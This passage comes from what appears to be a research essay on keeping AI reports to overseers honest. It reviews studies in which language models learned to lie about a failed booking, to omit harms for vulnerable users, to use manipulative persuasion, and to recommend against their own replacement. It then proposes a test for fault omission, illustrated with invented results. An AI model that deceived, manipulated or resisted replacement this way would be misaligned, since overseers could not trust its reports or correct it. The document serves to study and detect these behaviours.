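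According to the formula, either of two changes removes the incentive to build reliance. If training gives a message no credit for later approval, γ is 0. If the grader's ratings don't rise with the overseer's reliance, α is 0 and the threshold is at least 1, which γ can't exceed. Short sessions also help, but only if the overseer's reliance resets between them, and clearing the model's memory doesn't reset it.

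Checking individual messages is not enough, because an adviser can stay within a limit on each message's influence while the person's reliance on it keeps growing. Oberman proves that this can happen if the limit rises with the current level of reliance. A fixed cap on reliance limits how much control the person can lose from then on, but it may leave the adviser with a reason to build reliance up to the cap.

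This result is theoretical, and the people in the model only follow the advice or ignore it. They never use the content of a message to form their own plan, which is what an overseer is supposed to do with a report. The result therefore identifies an incentive that a designer should look for, but the 15-round limit does not apply directly to real overseers.

### Path-specific training in two small games

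In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) trained agents with a path-specific objective in two one-step games without language. In the first game, a player is strong nine times in ten and weak otherwise. The player chooses to defend or retreat, and an opponent who sees this choice wants to attack only weak players. The player earns 2 points for not being attacked and 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

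Ordinary training produced a player that always defends. The opponent then never attacks, so a weak player earns 2. If it retreated, it would reveal its weakness and earn only 1. The path-specific objective left out the effect of the player's choice on the opponent, so a weak player retreated to earn the extra point.

The player became honest only because it preferred the honest action for other reasons. If weak players had earned the extra point for defending, path-specific training would have kept the deceptive signal. The database agent likewise has a separate reason to give a selective report when that takes less work than a full one.

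In the second game, the player sees a number and sends a signal to someone who must bet on that number. The player receives reward only through that person's bet. When Sahbane and colleagues cut this path, every signal received the same reward, so the player learned nothing. A separate reward for informative reports has to solve this problem.

Sahbane and colleagues also tested shielding, which starts with a policy known to be honest and replaces it only with a better one that passes a check for deception. Shielding found the best honest policy in both games. But the check went through every possible situation, which they expect to become impractical in larger problems.

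Neither *MONA* nor Sahbane and colleagues trained a language model with a path-specific objective on conversations about its own shutdown. The studies of manipulation and persuasion discussed next did not do so either, but they show which habits a model might bring to such training and how much its words could affect an overseer.

### Habits from other training

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on positive and negative ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book a ticket and received an error message that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the user might not want to travel after all. In another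 task, users were considering something harmful, such as smoking for the first time, and the model learned to leave out the negative consequences.

The researchers tried to remove this behaviour while continuing to reward good ratings. Mixing in examples of safe behaviour did little, even when these made up 75% of the training data. They also used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the data. In the booking task, the trained model then stopped lying about the booking but tried harder to talk users out of travelling. Soares and colleagues had warned that penalties for deception would have this kind of effect.

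When only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model also learned to identify them from their descriptions and gave it only to them. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language detected no change, so a developer can't assume a model is free of such behavior just because it passed general safety tests. The results don't measure how often this happens in practice, because language models played all the users and Williams and colleagues chose tasks in which they expected trouble.

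Newer models also use manipulative language in tests. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Google DeepMind researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as persuading a participant to oppose a policy. When they told it to use manipulative techniques, 30.3% of its responses in the policy conversations contained at least one, most often an appeal to fear or guilt or an attack on an outside group. When they gave it the goal without that instruction and told it not to deceive anyone, the rate was 8.8%.

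The researchers didn't measure the rate for a model without a goal, so it is unclear how much of the 8.8% came from having one. The rest may be habit, which a path-specific objective would leave in place. To separate the two, a developer needs to compare the messages a model writes when it has a stake in the outcome with those it writes when it doesn't.

### How persuasive a report could be

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how well several AI models persuade people when told to. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the experiments on political attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with an AI model or a human persuader.

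The AI models shifted ratings by 4.6 points more than elite debaters, who included four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid preparation and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. After more coaching, including practice against the AI that had beaten them, they still trailed by 4.1 points. In a separate experiment, AI raised more than three times as much money for a charity as professional canvassers did.

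The AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person. The debaters' replies had averaged 54 words and taken about 95 seconds, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI persuaded people mainly by supplying more information. But they changed length and speed together, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

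This makes it harder to protect an overseer by screening out manipulative language, because a report could persuade through the number of facts it contains. Shorter reports would reduce that influence but leave less room to describe the fault. The results concern political views and donations, and the models were told to persuade, so the results don't show what a model would do when reporting on its own work. They do suggest that a model with a leftover motive to influence its overseer could be good at it.

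### Comparing reports with and without a stake

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) compared how models decide when they do and don't face replacement. The researchers gave each model test scores for two AI systems and asked whether the better one should replace the other. The model answered once as the current system and once as the proposed replacement. The researchers counted how often the model, given the same scores, recommended keeping the current system in the first role but replacing it in the second.

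Across 1,000 scenarios, this rate ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 Fast, and it was above 40% for 13 of the 23 models. A model that answered at random would have a rate of 25%, but it would reverse in the opposite direction equally often. Migliarini and colleagues describe such opposite reversals as extremely rare. The models also took a third role, as an outside judge. Those with the highest rates departed from their judgement in this neutral role mainly when they were in danger of being replaced.

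A developer can adapt this method to test for omissions in reports:

1. Collect several hundred jobs with planted faults, and list the facts about each fault that an overseer needs.
2. Give the model the records of each job and ask it to report to an overseer who will decide whether the job continues.
3. In half of the prompts, say that the model will carry on with the job if the overseer approves. In the other half, say that another system will take over and that the model's own task ends with the report.
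4. Have a grader who doesn't know which version the model saw check each report against the list.

The overseer's decision should matter equally in both versions. If the model read in the second version that the decision had no effect, it might write a shorter report simply because nobody needed it.

Suppose the model omits the fault in 31% of 200 reports when its task depends on the decision, and in 12% of 200 when it doesn't. All 400 prompts describe different jobs. The gap is 19 percentage points, with a standard error of

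$$\sqrt{\frac{0.31\times 0.69}{200}+\frac{0.12\times 0.88}{200}} \approx 0.04,$$

or about 4 points. A 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 11 to 27 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The calculation would not apply to 200 reports on the same few jobs, because those results wouldn't be independent.

If the developer assigned the versions at random, such a gap shows that telling the model about its stake made it omit more faults, but not why. The model may have learned to protect its reward, or it may be imitating stories in which machines resist being switched off. To find out whether a path-specific objective helps, the developer should train two copies of the same model, one whose reward includes the decision's effect and one whose reward leaves it out, and compare their gaps. If the second copy omitted the fault in 14% of reports when told about its stake and 12% otherwise,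 its gap would be 2 points. The two gaps would differ by 17 points, with a standard error of about 5.

### When the test finds no gap

A test of this size could miss a small gap. If the true omission rates were 16% and 12%, for example, the difference would be about as large as the standard error. The average can also hide a large effect on a few people. Suppose a model omits every fault when it writes to the most trusting 2% of overseers but otherwise has the same 12% rate in both versions. Its overall gap would be less than 2 points. The prompts should therefore describe many kinds of overseer, and the developer should examine the results for each kind.

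The model may also omit faults equally often in both versions, perhaps because selective reports are easier to write, or because the model acts to keep the job going no matter which system does it. The developer can test the second explanation with a third version of the prompt, where the model reviews a job it had no part in.

A model that recognises the test may behave better than usual. Migliarini and colleagues told two versions of one model that they were being evaluated. The rate fell from 33.2% to 19.7% for the version that reasons before it answers, but not for the other. The drop could be chance, because the reasoning version's rate varied by about 15 points between runs even when it wasn't told. Even so, the prompts should look like ordinary work.

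Low rates can also have a bad cause. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by almost any competitor, including some with lower reported scores. Similarly, an agent that exaggerates every fault would never omit one, so the grader should count false alarms as well as omissions. Migliarini and colleagues also warn developers not to train a model to do well on their test, because this could hide the behaviour without removing its cause, and the same warning applies to the comparison of reports.

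### Comparing overseers' decisions with a neutral report

Counting omissions doesn't show whether the reports change anyone's decision. In the policy conversations with Gemini 3 Pro, the share of responses with manipulative techniques more than tripled when the model had instructions to manipulate, but the instructions had no significant extra effect on participants. Counting omissions also misses any effect of a report's order and wording.

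The developer should therefore give the reports to real overseers and compare their decisions with those of overseers who read a neutral report. Another system could write the neutral report from the job's records, following a fixed template. The neutral report should be about as long as the agent's, since length may affect how persuasive a report is. The following results are invented, with 200 overseers for each type of report and each type of job.

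| Report | Faulty jobs that overseers let continue | Sound jobs that overseers stop |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's report, with a stake | 34% | 6% |
| Agent's report, without a stake | 30% | 7% |
| Neutral report | 15% | 10% |

The agent's stake changes the rate at which overseers continue faulty jobs by only 4 points, with a standard error of almost 5. But even without a stake, the agent's reports lead overseers to continue twice as many faulty jobs as they do with the neutral report, a difference of 15 points with a standard error of about 4. A developer who compared only the first two rows would miss this and might conclude that the reports were safe. The 15-point difference could come from an old habit, a biased grader or a report that was easier to write, none of which would necessarily show up in the comparison of stakes.

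The neutral report must present both sides. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, participants who didn't talk to the model read cards that favoured one side. This design measures what a conversation adds to one-sided text, but not how far either moved people from the view they would have formed after a balanced account. The study found significant differences between participants in India and those in the UK or US in 22 of 24 comparisons. A developer should therefore run the test with the people who will oversee the agent.
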